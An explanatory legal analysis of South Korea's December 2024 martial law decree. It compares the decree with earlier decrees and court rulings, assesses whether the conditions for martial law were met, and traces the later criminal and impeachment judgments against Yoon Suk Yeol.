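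In *Symposium on South Korea's Martial Law Declaration Part 3*, Won (2025) applies Article 4 to the decree. The state must officially proclaim a real emergency, and Won finds that there was none. Each measure's duration, area and scope must be limited to what the situation strictly requires. The state must also tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which obligations it is suspending and why.

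Even if the emergency was real, clause 3 fails the second requirement because it had no limit on any of the three points. Won adds that clauses 2 and 3 had no direct connection with the emergency Yoon described. Yoon mainly complained about impeachments and budget cuts in the Assembly, and military control of newspapers would not have restored the budget. He also spoke of pro-North Korean forces, which gives clause 2 a thin link to his stated purpose, but clause 3 applied to every publisher in the country, including those with no connection to such forces.

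People could apply this test on the night of the decree. *South Korea*, a statement Amnesty International issued the same day, noted the reported controls on media and publishers and said such measures must be exceptional, strictly necessary, proportionate and temporary. Amnesty did not call the media controls unlawful, but it asked Yoon to explain himself.

The government never sent the notice to the United Nations. When an earlier government prepared to join the Covenant in 1985, it wanted to opt out of Article 4, which requires the notice, partly because it did not want to inform North Korea of an emergency in the South. South Korea joined in 1990 without that reservation. According to Won, the 2024 notice should have listed freedom of expression, assembly and association, and the protection against arbitrary arrest. But martial law lasted only six hours, and observers that night could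 not have known whether the government was sending a notice.

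## Had Korean courts already struck down decrees worded like this one?

Korean courts had already struck down decrees with largely similar wording. In November and December 2018 the Supreme Court, which hears final criminal appeals, declared two martial law decrees from the 1970s void, and the 2024 decree repeats several of their bans. In 1997 the same court had held that using troops to keep members out of the National Assembly subverts the constitutional order, the aim that makes a riot an insurrection. But the older decrees did not ban the parliament by name or order doctors back to work, so a reader in 2024 had no ruling that directly addressed those two provisions.

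### The decrees of 1972, 1979 and 1980

On 17 October 1972, President Park Chung-hee declared martial law nationwide, and his martial law commander issued a decree the same day. Another commander issued a decree for Busan on 18 October 1979. Park had just expelled the opposition leader Kim Young-sam from the National Assembly, and, as West (1997) recounts in *Martial Lawlessness*, large protests had broken out in Kim's home region.

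The summaries of the two older decrees below come from 2018 Supreme Court of Korea rulings: case 2016Do1397 for the 1972 decree, and case 2016Do14781, decided two weeks earlier, for the Busan decree.

| Subject | October 1972 | Busan, October 1979 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Not named | Not named | Ban on all its activities |
| Politics and gatherings | Ban on political gatherings and demonstrations; permits for all others | Ban on all gatherings, demonstrations and group activities | Ban on all political activity |
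| Speech | Ban on making up or spreading rumours | The same, plus a ban on talk that divides the nation | Ban on fake news, manipulation of opinion and false propaganda |
| Press | Censorship before publication | Censorship before publication | "Control" by the Martial Law Command |
| Work | Ban on slowdowns and on leaving work without good reason | The same | Ban on strikes, slowdowns and rallies that stir up disorder; order to doctors |
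| Universities | Closure for the time being | Closure for the time being | No clause |
| Violators | Search and detention without a warrant | Arrest, detention, seizure and search without a warrant | Arrest, detention and search without a warrant |

Apart from the clause on doctors, Won found the 2024 decree's wording very close to that of decrees from the 1970s and 1980s. The drafters replaced "rumours" with "fake news" and left the universities open. Parents still spent the night wondering whether schools would open in the morning, according to Asia Business Daily's *Proclamation Orders 'Punishment' and 'Ban on Political Activities'... A Comparison with 1979* (2024).

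That comparison uses two other decrees. The first, issued on 27 October 1979, the day after Park Chung-hee's assassination, required permits for outdoor gatherings and banned demonstrations, but did not ban political activity in general. The second, Proclamation No. 10, was issued on 17 May 1980 as General Chun Doo-hwan took power. It ordered the "suspension of political activities", which makes it the closest match to clause 1. The suspension was still in force on 22 October, when the country voted on a new constitution, according to the National Election Commission's *The 5th National Referendum*.

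Earlier rulers had disabled the parliament by other means. The National Election Commission's *The 8th Presidential Election* records that Park Chung-hee dissolved it and suspended the parties in a special statement in 1972. His martial law commander therefore had no parliamentary or party activity left to ban. In 1980 soldiers occupied the parliament building. The 2024 decree itself banned parliamentary activity, so anyone could check the ban against the constitution.

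The constitution in force in October 1972 would have given them no better legal basis. Its martial law article listed the same subjects for special measures as Article 77(3) does today, and neither list includes the legislature.

### Why the Supreme Court found two decrees void

Both 2018 cases reopened convictions that the Supreme Court had upheld, one in 1973 and the other in 1981. An army court sentenced one defendant to eight months, partly for an unrelated threat and partly on a charge of holding a banned gathering on 5 November 1972. The other defendant was accused of spreading a rumour in Busan on 20 October 1979 and was sentenced to two years. Lower courts granted retrials in 2015 and 2016 and acquitted both defendants on the martial law charges, in the Busan case partly because the charge was unproven. Prosecutors appealed, and the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeals,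 though the Busan defendant had died by then.

The court first had to decide whether judges may review a martial law decree. It reasoned that the Martial Law Act makes it a crime to disobey the commander's measures, so his decree determines what conduct is criminal and binds the public. Courts can therefore review it like any other government order when a case depends on it.

The court then considered whether the commander had been entitled to act. The old Act allowed special measures only in case of military necessity, and Article 9 of the present Act keeps that condition. The court read the phrase strictly, requiring that war or a comparable upheaval had actually caused disorder so extreme that it endangered the state or the constitution. The police also had to be completely unable to cope, and troops had to be indispensable for removing the direct cause.

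Neither decree came close to meeting the legal requirements for martial law. The 1972 commander was trying to prevent resistance to Park Chung-hee's new constitution, and the Busan commander was suppressing protests against the regime that constitution had created.

The court also found that the contents of the decrees infringed freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association, as well as academic freedom and university autonomy, and breached the warrant requirement. It found the ban on "all acts" of making up or spreading rumours too vague and too broad, because criminal law has to be clear enough for a person of ordinary judgement to foresee what it forbids.

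Under such decrees, a person could be tried for a remark made in a barbershop. On 22 October 1972, a customer in Seoul allegedly said that the armoured vehicles outside the National Assembly were in firing position and asked whether they would shoot the people or the communists. A military court tried him under the Martial Law Act. A Seoul court acquitted him when he was 84, the reporter Shinwon Yoon (2020) writes in *An 80-Year-Old Imprisoned for Criticizing Park Chung-hee at a Barber Shop*.

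### Arrest without a warrant

The 2018 holding on warrants is puzzling, because the old constitutions, like today's, expressly allowed special measures on warrants under martial law. Neither ruling explains at any length how a decree can breach a requirement that the constitution allows it to relax.

Perhaps the permission never applied. Without a military necessity, the commander had no special powers, so the ordinary rule on warrants remained in force. On this reading, the 2024 decree's closing notice was unlawful only if the emergency was not real.

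In May 2018 the Supreme Court of Korea (2018) ruled on the warrant clause of Emergency Measure No. 9, a presidential order of the 1970s that was not a martial law decree. It held the clause void from the outset because excluding warrants altogether denied the rule of law. If this stricter limit also applies to martial law, a commander may loosen the warrant procedure, for example by letting soldiers arrest a suspect first and go to a judge afterwards, but may not abolish it.

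The 2024 notice would fail that test even in a war. It applied to a breach of any clause of the decree, from attending a parliamentary session to staying away from a hospital, and it did not provide for a judge at any stage. But Article 9 lists arrest, detention and search, so a careful reader could not have been sure which reading the court would choose. The notice was a reason for alarm, but it was a much less certain breach of the constitution than the ban on the National Assembly.

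### Strikers, doctors and "anti-state forces"

The 2018 tests also apply to the rest of the decree, though unevenly. Clause 4 banned strikes, slowdowns and rallies that stir up social disorder. Its drafters could point out that Article 9 lists collective action, and that they banned only some strikes, whereas the decree of 27 October 1979 banned all strikes without just cause. The Supreme Court also did not include the right to strike among the rights that the two older decrees infringed, although both decrees restricted work stoppages.

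The limit in clause 4 is hard to apply, however, because a rail strike works by disrupting other people's lives. A driver thinking of joining one on 4 December would have had to guess whether a general would call the disruption "social disorder", and could have been arrested for guessing wrong. The court found a very similar fault in the ban on rumours. Clause 4 also had to be justified by military necessity, but the decree did not name a strike that was hampering the army.

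Clause 5 ordered medical staff to return to work within 48 hours. The older decrees had no similar clause, since they gave orders to workers in general and never to one profession. The clause arose from the dispute over medical school places, in which many trainee doctors had resigned. Counted from the decree's official start, the deadline would have expired at 23:00 on 5 December.

Vagueness is a smaller problem here, since a trainee who had walked out knew that the clause applied to them. It is less clear whether it covered someone who had resigned and found another job. The more serious problem is whether the commander had the legal power to give this order. Article 9 lets a commander restrict collective action, which he might use against a strike. Forcing someone who has resigned to go back to work is different from restricting a strike, and Article 12 of the constitution forbids involuntary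 labour except under an Act and by lawful procedure.

The decree's provision on doctors addressed a dispute over how many doctors the country should train, which falls outside the court's definition of military necessity. A war that filled hospitals with wounded soldiers could justify mobilising doctors under a statute written for that purpose, but the decree cited no such statute and mentioned no wounded. Anyone who knew the definition and had followed the year's news could see the mismatch. Asia Business Daily reported that doctors' representatives objected to the word "punish" and suspended their participation in the government's Special Committee on Medical Reform.

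Clause 6 promised to spare ordinary citizens inconvenience. It has a precedent in Proclamation No. 10 of 1980, which guaranteed the freedom of daily life and normal economic activity. But the 2024 clause added an exception for "anti-state forces" and others who sought to overthrow the system, and in the Korean text that Park reproduces, it protected only "good" ordinary citizens.

The decree did not define these people or say who would identify them. The court's rule on vagueness does not strictly apply to clause 6, because the rule concerns crimes and the clause created none. But soldiers reading it would understand that some citizens deserved less consideration than others, and the president had suggested who those citizens might be in a speech an hour earlier. In that speech, Yun notes, the president accused the National Assembly of trying to overthrow the liberal democratic system. Anyone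 who had watched it could see that "anti-state forces" might include elected members of parliament.

### The 1997 ruling on Chun Doo-hwan

The Supreme Court's judgment of 17 April 1997 (case 96Do3376) concerned Chun and 16 others. Part of it dealt with events at the National Assembly after Chun's group extended martial law nationwide. At about 1:45 a.m. on 18 May 1980, three officers and 95 soldiers occupied the building, supported by eight light armoured vehicles and four tanks, according to Asia Business Daily's news analysis *Yoon* (2024). They turned members away, and the Assembly stopped functioning. West writes that Chun dissolved the Assembly, but the court found that the soldiers had made it unable to exercise its authority.

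The defendants had not formally abolished anything, but the court held that this did not matter. Under *Supreme Court Decision 96Do3376* (1997), a person subverts the constitutional order by making a state organ unable to function properly "for some time", even if the organ still formally exists.

Insurrection also requires violence or the threat of it. According to thanktolaw, an unsigned legal explainer, the court found that the extension of martial law itself met this requirement, because it threatened people with the loss of their basic rights and put pressure on other state institutions. Any martial law naturally has these effects, but that was no defence for people who used them to overturn the constitution.

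The resemblance to 2024 was plain, and President Yoon tried to answer it on 12 December. He said that fewer than 300 soldiers could not hold so large a building and that he had not stopped members from going in. The first point is weak, because Chun's side had managed with 98 in 1980. The second is stronger, because the 2024 Assembly voted within about two and a half hours of the declaration, whereas the 1980 Assembly was shut for a long time. If the test were how long the parliament was out of action, Yoon would have a fair case.

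The trial court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 looked at his purpose instead. According to the summary in Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life*, the judges found that he meant to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable period and had made no plan for withdrawing the troops. They also relied on the decree, whose purpose they considered "clear on its face" because it banned the Assembly's activities outright and threatened violators with punishment.

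The same judges held that declaring martial law is not normally insurrection. It becomes insurrection if the declaration's content reveals an attempt to use powers that martial law does not confer, or to paralyse a constitutional body for a considerable period. Clause 1 was therefore a sign of possible insurrection, as well as a constitutional defect, to someone reading the decree at 23:30. The text alone could not settle whether this was insurrection, because the 1997 ruling concerned soldiers at the doors, and the helicopters did not land until 23:48.

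### How much a reader in 2024 could borrow

The record supports the criticism that Korean courts are willing to rule against martial law only once it is safely over. The judges who might have helped the two defendants in 1973 and 1981 upheld their convictions, and the courts took more than 35 years to correct them. A typist who refused to copy out the 1972 decree could not have counted on a court's protection.

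By December 2024, though, the corrections were six years old. The court had also ruled that the older decrees were void from the beginning under the constitutions and the statute of their own time, so its objection did not depend on the standards of a later democracy. In 2022 the full bench went further and ruled that the state must compensate people punished under Emergency Measure No. 9, treating the order, the investigations and the trials as a single unlawful course of action (Supreme Court of Korea, *대법원 2022. 8. 30. 선고 전원합의체 판결 요지* (2022)). This included the actions of officials who merely applied a plainly void order, although the court did not decide whether any of them was personally guilty.

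The objection that each ruling depended on its own facts is harder to answer. The court found no military necessity in 1972 or 1979 after looking at the condition of the country, and it said that a president's decision in a grave crisis deserves respect. A reader in December 2024 could use the court's definition of military necessity but still had to apply it to the facts of that time. It is also uncertain whether the court would have struck down the older decrees for vague wording alone, because it drew a single conclusion from all their faults together. And a judgment on an old decree does not cancel a new one, which stays in effect until somebody lifts it or a court reviews it.

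A newsreader could have learned from these rulings that the country's highest criminal court had already rejected a ban on "rumours" much like clause 2, in decrees with the same threat of arrest without a warrant. They could also have learned that the law had a demanding test for the military need on which every clause depended. This would not have been enough to conclude that the 2024 decree was void.

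People searched old case law that night. After the Assembly's vote but before Yoon responded, a reporter found a 1955 Supreme Court ruling on whether martial law ends without the president's action (Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court*). Later that morning the opposition politician Cho Kuk cited the judgment on Chun and the blocking of lawmakers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cho Kuk* (2024). The two 2018 rulings are short, at seven pages each.

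## Were the conditions for declaring martial law met, and could an outsider tell?

Yoon's declaration did not meet the conditions for martial law. The Constitutional Court found that South Korea faced no emergency of the kind the law requires and that Yoon had skipped the main procedural steps. An outsider could see much of the problem with the claimed emergency in the televised address, because Yoon mostly complained about how the opposition used its votes in parliament. The procedural failures happened largely out of public view, and some became known only through criminal investigations.

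If there were no valid grounds for declaring martial law, even a clause of the decree that might have been lawful in a war, such as the ban on demonstrations, had no legal basis.

### The reasons in the address

Yoon spent most of the address on the opposition Democratic Party, which held 170 of the Assembly's 300 seats according to The Korea Times' *South Korea President Yoon Suk Yeol declares emergency martial law* (2024). In the long excerpts quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon Declares 'Emergency Martial Law'*, he counted 22 impeachment motions against officials since his government took office in May 2022, and said the tenth since the new Assembly began work in June was under way. He named the interior and defence ministers, the auditor general and the head of the broadcasting regulator as targets. He also accused the opposition of impeaching prosecutors, intimidating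 judges and cutting budgets for fighting drug crime and protecting public safety.

Yoon promised to eradicate "pro-North anti-state forces", but in the quoted passages he doesn't mention an attack, an armed group or a riot. He called the Assembly's use of its budget and impeachment powers "anti-state", and the Assembly itself a den of criminals. News agencies took the "anti-state forces" to be the opposition, which held a majority in parliament, as in an AFP report that first appeared at 23:41 Seoul time, Fortune's *South Korea's president, describing opposition as 'anti-state forces', declares martial law* (2024). A listener who believed the whole address would have concluded that the president and parliament were in a bitter deadlock.

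The stated reasons were public almost at once. Daum's *South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declares martial law* (2024), a news portal's copy of an English-language report, is timestamped 22:39. But the page has a photograph from after midnight, so somebody must have updated it, and some of the text may also have been added after 22:39.

The Korea Times reported the constitution's conditions alongside the address that night, but its summary was too loose. It said a president may declare martial law in a war, an armed conflict or a national emergency, "or when public safety and order require it". In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, a threat to public order is enough only "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency", and only if dealing with it requires troops. A reader who relied on the newspaper could have thought that a drug problem was sufficient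 grounds for martial law.

### What the law counts as an emergency

Article 77(1) requires both a situation comparable to war and a need for soldiers to deal with it. Unless the country is fighting an enemy, Article 2 of the Martial Law Act also requires disturbances that, in Umeda's summary, "considerably impede" the administration and the courts.

Under that wording, the disorder itself must be stopping the government from working. If a government stalls because parliament rejects its budget, the problem is serious, but rioters did not cause it. This point was especially useful to an outsider, who could apply it without first deciding how bad the deadlock was.

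Yoon later tried to meet this requirement in an address on 12 December, which Asia Business Daily printed in full. He said he had judged the paralysis to be a collapse of administrative and judicial functions "due to social disorder". The closest he came to describing disorder in the streets was a count of 178 rallies since his election, five or six a month, calling for his resignation or impeachment. He did not say that the police had lost control of any of them.

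The Constitutional Court required an actual crisis that the police could not manage, as the Supreme Court had in its 2018 rulings on the older decrees. According to Hong, the Constitutional Court held that a president may not declare martial law in anticipation of a crisis or to promote public welfare, and that his own sense of crisis is not enough.

### Was the government paralysed?

The court compared Yoon's complaints with the situation on 3 December. Only two of the 22 impeachment motions had led to trials that were still pending, according to Asia Business Daily's text of the ruling. One concerned a prosecutor and the other the head of the broadcasting regulator.

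Pending trials are a better measure of paralysis than the number of impeachment motions, because impeached officials lose their powers only while they wait for a verdict. But pending trials don't capture all the disruption. Yoon pointed out on 12 December that many officials had resigned before the Assembly could impeach them, and that others had been suspended for long periods despite having done nothing wrong. That disruption was real, but a president can replace a minister who resigns.

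The disputed laws had not taken effect, because Yoon had vetoed some and the government had not yet promulgated the others. His ordinary power to resist legislation was therefore working.

The budget complaint failed because the cuts had not taken effect. They applied to the 2025 budget, and in December 2024 the government was still spending the 2024 budget. Only the Assembly's budget committee had approved the cuts, and the full chamber had yet to vote.

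An outsider could have learned within minutes that the budget cuts had passed only in committee, because The Korea Times reported it. But *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*, an analysis that the Washington think tank CSIS published just after martial law ended, says the Assembly itself had cut the budget the week before. A reader who saw only that version would have thought the cuts were final. The number of pending impeachment trials and the status of the bills were also on the public record, but finding them took more work than reading a news report.

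The court added that even if the Assembly had acted illegally, Yoon had ordinary remedies. He could return bills, and impeached officials could defend themselves before the Constitutional Court.

The deadlock was real, though, and the justices did not excuse the Assembly. They were concerned that it had used impeachment to politically pressure the government, based only on suspicions of illegality. They noted that, for the first time in the country's constitutional history, the opposition had acted alone to push a budget with cuts and no increases through committee. They also said that Yoon's belief that the Assembly was abusing its power deserved political respect, and that the Assembly should have listened to the minority and sought a compromise.

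But the court did not blame only one side. Yoon had a chance to win over voters in the April 2024 parliamentary election, about two years into his term, and the court held that a disappointing result gave him no right to exclude the people who had voted for the opposition. An outsider could therefore have agreed with most of Yoon's political complaints and still rejected martial law as a response.

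Yoon's speech of 12 December also made a security argument. He cited three Chinese nationals who had flown drones in June to film an American aircraft carrier in Busan, and another man who had filmed the intelligence service's headquarters in November. He said the opposition was blocking a change to the espionage law that would cover people spying for countries other than North Korea. He also cited North Korean missiles, jamming of satellite navigation signals and balloons. These are closer to a military threat than a budget vote is, but they do not show that the country needed martial law. The authorities had caught the people with drones, and soldiers could not close the gap in the espionage law, which required an amendment.

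### The election fraud claim

Yoon's gravest allegation was that election fraud had produced the opposition's majority. If that were true, he could have argued that he was defending the constitution against an illegitimate parliament. *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*, a comparative-law article in Diritti Comparati, similarly describes his case as a claim that "anti-state forces" had captured the Assembly through a fraudulent election.

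Yoon did not make this argument in the parts of the 3 December address that the newspapers quoted. On 12 December he said there had been "many more serious matters" that he could not reveal earlier, and then turned to the National Election Commission, which runs South Korea's elections. According to Yoon, North Korea had attacked the Commission's computers in the second half of 2023. The Commission at first refused an inspection by the intelligence service and later allowed it to examine only a small part of its equipment. The inspectors found that a hacker could easily alter data and that some passwords were as simple as "12345".

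The weaknesses Yoon described in that speech would be alarming in any election system, but he did not say that anyone had used them to manipulate an election. He went further in January 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Releases Handwritten Statement on Facebook* quotes him as claiming "abundant evidence" of fraud and asking whether this was not an emergency equal to war or armed conflict.

The court held that suspicion of fraud does not amount to an actual crisis. It also noted that the Commission said it had dealt with most of the weaknesses before the April 2024 election. The Commission had let the public watch the storage sites for early and postal ballots on camera around the clock and had added a verification step to the count.

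Yoon said he needed soldiers because searching the National Election Commission under a warrant was practically impossible, since it has constitutional status and judges sit on it. But difficulty getting a warrant does not create an emergency, and by his own account the hacking had come to light at least eleven months before he declared martial law. The court held that suspicions about an election should be resolved through political, institutional or judicial processes.

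Nobody watching on 3 December could have weighed this claim, because Yoon had not yet made it. An outsider also could not rule out secret intelligence about, say, an imminent North Korean attack. Amnesty International USA's statement on the declaration was suitably careful, saying it was "not clear" that the stated reasons met the threshold in the Martial Law Act. The possibility of a secret threat justified uncertainty about the emergency, but it was a weaker reason to trust the declaration, since a president facing an attack would have had every reason to tell the people he was asking to obey.

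### Martial law as a warning

Yoon's other main defence was that he never meant to impose martial law in the usual sense. On 12 December he said he had declared it to tell the public what the opposition was doing and warn the opposition to stop. He said he had told the defence minister that only a small force would go in and would leave as soon as the Assembly voted. If he had wanted to paralyse parliament, he argued, he would have acted at a weekend, cut off the building's power and water, and restricted broadcasting.

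The court rejected this defence. If the soldiers were there as a symbol, Yoon did not need them to restore order. The claim that the ban on the Assembly was symbolic fails for the same reason.

The facts do not fit the defence well either. The decree included a clause on the media, and the interior minister's timetable listed the Assembly and mentioned cutting off power and water. The court also found that Yoon had ordered troops to break down the door and pull out the people inside because the Assembly did not yet have enough members for a vote.

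The investigators' account of the planning casts further doubt on Yoon's justification, because it suggests he was considering martial law months before the budget cuts he later gave as a reason. Yoon said he began to consider it when the opposition threatened to impeach the auditor general and senior prosecutors. The Korea Times, citing the indictment and investigation records, dates his interest to before the April 2024 election. At a secret meeting in late March or early April, he told security officials that emergency powers were the only way forward and that the military had to step up. He raised the subject with Kim Yong-hyun, who became defence minister in September, at least seven times before Kim drafted the papers in late November.

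In a separate case, Yoon received a 30-year sentence over 2024 drone flights towards North Korea. He is accused of ordering the flights to raise tensions and create grounds for martial law, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). His lawyers said the flights were a response to thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons North Korea had sent south. He had appealed by July 2026. If the accusation is true, it would suggest Yoon knew the country did not yet have the emergency he needed to declare martial law.

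Yoon also argued that courts had no authority to review the declaration. ABC News' *South Korean president says martial law was an act of governance* reports his position that it was an act of governance and could not be investigated. In the December speech he compared it to a pardon or a diplomatic decision, and said that only the Assembly could check it, by voting to end martial law. The Constitutional Court disagreed, holding that it could review even a highly political decision in an impeachment trial because such trials are meant to protect the constitution from senior officials who break it.

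### The meeting before the address

The court held that the State Council had to deliberate on the choice of a martial law commander as well as on the declaration itself.

The Korea Times gives the fullest account of that evening. From 20:00, Yoon personally phoned the justice minister, the foreign minister and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and summoned them to his office. Six of those who came pleaded with him, warning that he would wipe out seventy years of democracy. Yoon replied that he had thought about it for a long time and that not even his wife knew. The defence minister told them it was too late to change course because troops were on standby and the media were expecting an address at 22:00.

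A State Council meeting needs 11 members present. Oh Young-ju, the minister for small businesses, arrived as the eleventh at 22:17. Yoon announced his decision, left the room, and was on air at 22:23. Won says the deliberation lasted five minutes and that no minutes of it exist.

The Constitutional Court counted the prime minister and nine other members. The newspaper's count of 11 probably includes Yoon, since the president is also a member of the State Council.

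A defender of Yoon could argue that this was a deliberation, though a short one. Yoon said on 12 December that many of those present had objected and that he had explained why he had to go ahead. The constitution does not require the Council's consent, so if Yoon had presented his plan, heard everyone out and then overruled them all, he would have complied with Article 89.

But the ministers who pleaded with Yoon did so before there was a quorum, and he treated the matter as settled. In the same speech, he said he had discussed the plan only with the defence minister and had "informed" the others. The court found that he did not tell them who the martial law commander would be or give other members a chance to express opinions, so they could hardly deliberate on the plan.

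Viewers could not have known about any of this when the address began. Even an uninvited minister could not have ruled out that the others had held a proper meeting without him.

### Signatures, public notice and word to the Assembly

The court found that neither Han nor the responsible ministers had countersigned the declaration, as Article 82 of the constitution requires. A minister who countersigns takes public responsibility for the act, and a refusal is visible on the document as a missing signature. People watching the television address could not tell that the signatures were missing, but a clerk at the ministry could have asked to see the signed document.

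The public notice requirement was easier to check. Article 3 of the Martial Law Act deals with announcing the declaration, according to KLRI's list of headings. The court found that Yoon failed to announce when martial law took effect, where it applied and who would command it. Anyone who heard the whole address could have noticed that he left out all three.

The decree then supplied the missing start time (23:00), area (the whole country) and commander (Park). Someone who had only the decree would have had no reason to suspect a gap. But the president had to give this notice in the declaration itself, and a commander cannot fix a president's declaration with an order whose authority depends on it. Yoon's account of the timing was also unclear. In *Full text of South Korean President Yoon agreeing to lift martial law*, he said he had declared it at 11 p.m., which was the decree's starting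 time but more than half an hour after his address.

The skipped steps also matter under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Won accepts that a televised address might seem to satisfy the Covenant's rule on official proclamation, but she argues that Yoon's did not count because he did not follow the domestic rules on deliberation and signatures.

Yoon also had to notify the National Assembly "without delay", and the court found that he did not. The Speaker's office was in the best position to know, since the notice should have gone there. Everyone else had only a weak sign at first, because the constitution sets no deadline in hours and a letter could still have been on its way at 23:00. By the time the members voted at 01:01, the delay was much harder to explain.

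Notifying the National Assembly would have acknowledged its role in reviewing martial law, but Yoon's decree banned it from meeting at all. His defenders could call his failure to give notice a harmless breach, since the Assembly's members learned of martial law from television and voted to end it within three hours, but the members did so in spite of him.

### The rulings of July and November 2026

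Criminal courts later examined the meeting and the paperwork in more detail. In January 2026 a trial court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison but partly cleared him over the meeting. Nine ministers had been absent, and the court found that he had not wronged two of them, who were told of the meeting but did not come.

The Seoul High Court overturned that part on 29 April 2026 and raised the sentence to seven years. It ruled that Yoon had violated the rights of all nine by summoning only the ministers he needed to push the declaration through, The Korea Times (2026) reports. Seven of the nine never heard about the meeting, and the other two received notice too late. The court found that Yoon had gathered a select few to simulate a formal meeting, according to Michigan Public (2026).

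The High Court also confirmed that Yoon had ordered a backdated proclamation to hide the flaws in the procedure. He gave the order after martial law had ended and later discarded the document. If it had survived, it could have misled anyone who later checked the paperwork into thinking the declaration was in order.

On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence in its first ruling on him. According to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court upholds 7-year prison term for ex-President Yoon* (2026), he stands convicted on every charge except one related to the false proclamation. The sentence covers what happened on 3 December as well as his use of presidential bodyguards to stop investigators from detaining him in January 2025, a press statement containing falsehoods, and an attempt to restrict access to a military commander's phone records. Yoon's lawyers said they would challenge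 the ruling's constitutionality.

The Constitutional Court found in its impeachment judgment that no real deliberation took place. The criminal courts later held that shutting ministers out was an abuse of power, which gives the ministers' right to deliberate a stronger legal basis than the impeachment judgment alone did.

The Supreme Court confirmed Yoon's acquittal in a related perjury case on 26 November 2026. As a witness at Han's trial in November 2025, Yoon had testified that he had already planned to hold a State Council meeting when Han suggested one. The special counsel, Cho Eun-suk, called this a lie, saying that Yoon first summoned six members without planning a formal session, then called in more at Han's suggestion to reach a quorum (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026)).

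The appeal court had found that the unusual circumstances of the meeting were not enough to prove that Yoon had lied, and the Supreme Court agreed that suspicion cannot replace evidence. The acquittal leaves open when he first decided to hold a meeting. It does not affect the July ruling, because a president can plan a meeting in advance and still give his ministers no chance to deliberate.

### When each defect became visible

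Whether an outsider could recognize some of the defects in this table depended on what they could look up or whom they could ask. "Only later" covers what emerged from criminal investigations and what Yoon admitted publicly after that night.

| Defect in the declaration | When it became visible | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| No war, fighting or breakdown of public order among the stated reasons | From the address | Compare the reasons with Article 77(1) and Article 2 of the Act |
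| No stated task that required soldiers | From the address | The complaints concern votes, budgets and impeachments |
| No starting time, area or commander announced | From the address | Listen for all three; the decree supplied them later |
| Budget cuts not yet final | Within hours | News reports that mentioned the committee vote |
| Only two impeachment trials pending, and disputed laws not in force | Within hours | Public records, for someone who searched them |
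| No notice to the Assembly | Within hours | Ask the Speaker's office |
| No real deliberation by the State Council | Only later | Yoon's speech of 12 December, then testimony and court findings |
| Nine ministers left out or told too late | Only later | Criminal investigation |
| No countersignatures | Only later | Court findings; an official could have asked for the document that night |
| Backdated proclamation | Only later | Criminal investigation; it did not exist on the night |

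## Why did the Constitutional Court remove the president?

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon because it found that he had broken the constitution gravely enough to justify dismissing an elected president. The judgment (2024Hun-Na8) rests on five things he did, including issuing the decree. Much of the evidence for the other four came from witnesses months later.

### How an impeachment works

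Under Article 65 of the constitution, the National Assembly can impeach a president for violating the constitution or the law if two-thirds of all its members, or 200, vote for it. The president immediately loses his powers, and the prime minister becomes acting president. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, published by ICONnect, describes this as a serious legitimacy problem because the president appoints the prime minister. The Constitutional Court then decides whether to remove the president permanently.

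Removing a president takes the votes of six justices. The court has nine seats, but only eight were filled when it ruled on Yoon, so three votes in his favour would have kept him in office. Two of the eight justices were due to retire on 18 April 2025, two weeks after the ruling. After that, a single vote in his favour would have been enough, if the court could have sat at all.

The court removed Yoon 111 days after the Assembly voted to impeach him. It had taken 63 days to reinstate Roh Moo-hyun in 2004 and 91 days to remove Park Geun-hye in 2017. In Yoon's case it held eleven full hearings and examined 16 witnesses, Hong writes. Yoon attended eight of the hearings and spoke for 70 minutes at the last one, according to The Korea Times' *Decoding ruling*.

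Prosecutors had meanwhile charged Yoon with insurrection in an ordinary criminal court. Cha and Kim point out in *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment* that the Constitutional Court may pause an impeachment during a criminal trial on the same facts but does not have to, and that it refused to pause Park's. The court did not wait for Yoon's trial either.

The National Assembly originally accused Yoon of crimes, including insurrection, in its impeachment motion, but in court it presented the same facts as breaches of the constitution, which made it easier for the case to go ahead. Yoon objected that the motion would never have won the required two-thirds vote without the insurrection charge. The court allowed the change because the underlying facts were the same, and it found no objective evidence for his claim about the vote. Its judgment of 4 April 2025 therefore does not decide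 whether Yoon committed insurrection.

### When a violation is grave enough

Article 65 does not mention how serious a violation must be. The court added that requirement itself. It first decides whether the official broke the law, then whether the violation was grave enough for removal. In Roh's case, the court found that he had breached his duty to stay neutral in elections, but that this was too minor to end his presidency, as The Diplomat (2025) recounts. Removing a president cancels the result of a national election, so it would be odd if any violation were enough.

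The court asked whether Yoon's violations betrayed the people's trust so badly that they were intolerable under the constitution. It also weighed the benefit of removing him against the loss it would cause the country.

Less than two weeks before ruling on Yoon in 2025, the same eight justices applied this test to Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, whom the Assembly had impeached while he was acting president. Four of them found that he had acted unconstitutionally by failing to appoint three Constitutional Court justices chosen by the Assembly. The court still reinstated him, because his conduct did not amount to a betrayal of public trust (JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025)).

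### Whether judges may review martial law at all

Yoon's argument that judges have no authority to review a declaration of martial law has some merit. A president may have secret intelligence and has to act fast, while judges review the decision later with more time, and the constitution already gives the Assembly a way to end martial law.

The court rejected the argument that declaring martial law is a political decision exempt from its review, because impeachment trials exist to protect the constitution from senior officials who break it. Article 77 of the constitution and the Martial Law Act set conditions for martial law, and whether a president met them is a question of law, even if the choice to use the power is not. It would also be strange if the court could remove a president for breaking election law but not for misusing the army.

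The court limited its answer to impeachment, so it did not have to decide whether an ordinary citizen could challenge a declaration of martial law in another kind of case.

Yoon also argued that the court had nothing left to judge, since martial law had ended within hours and done no damage. The court replied that the grounds for impeachment already existed by the time he lifted martial law.

### Troops, election computers and a list of names

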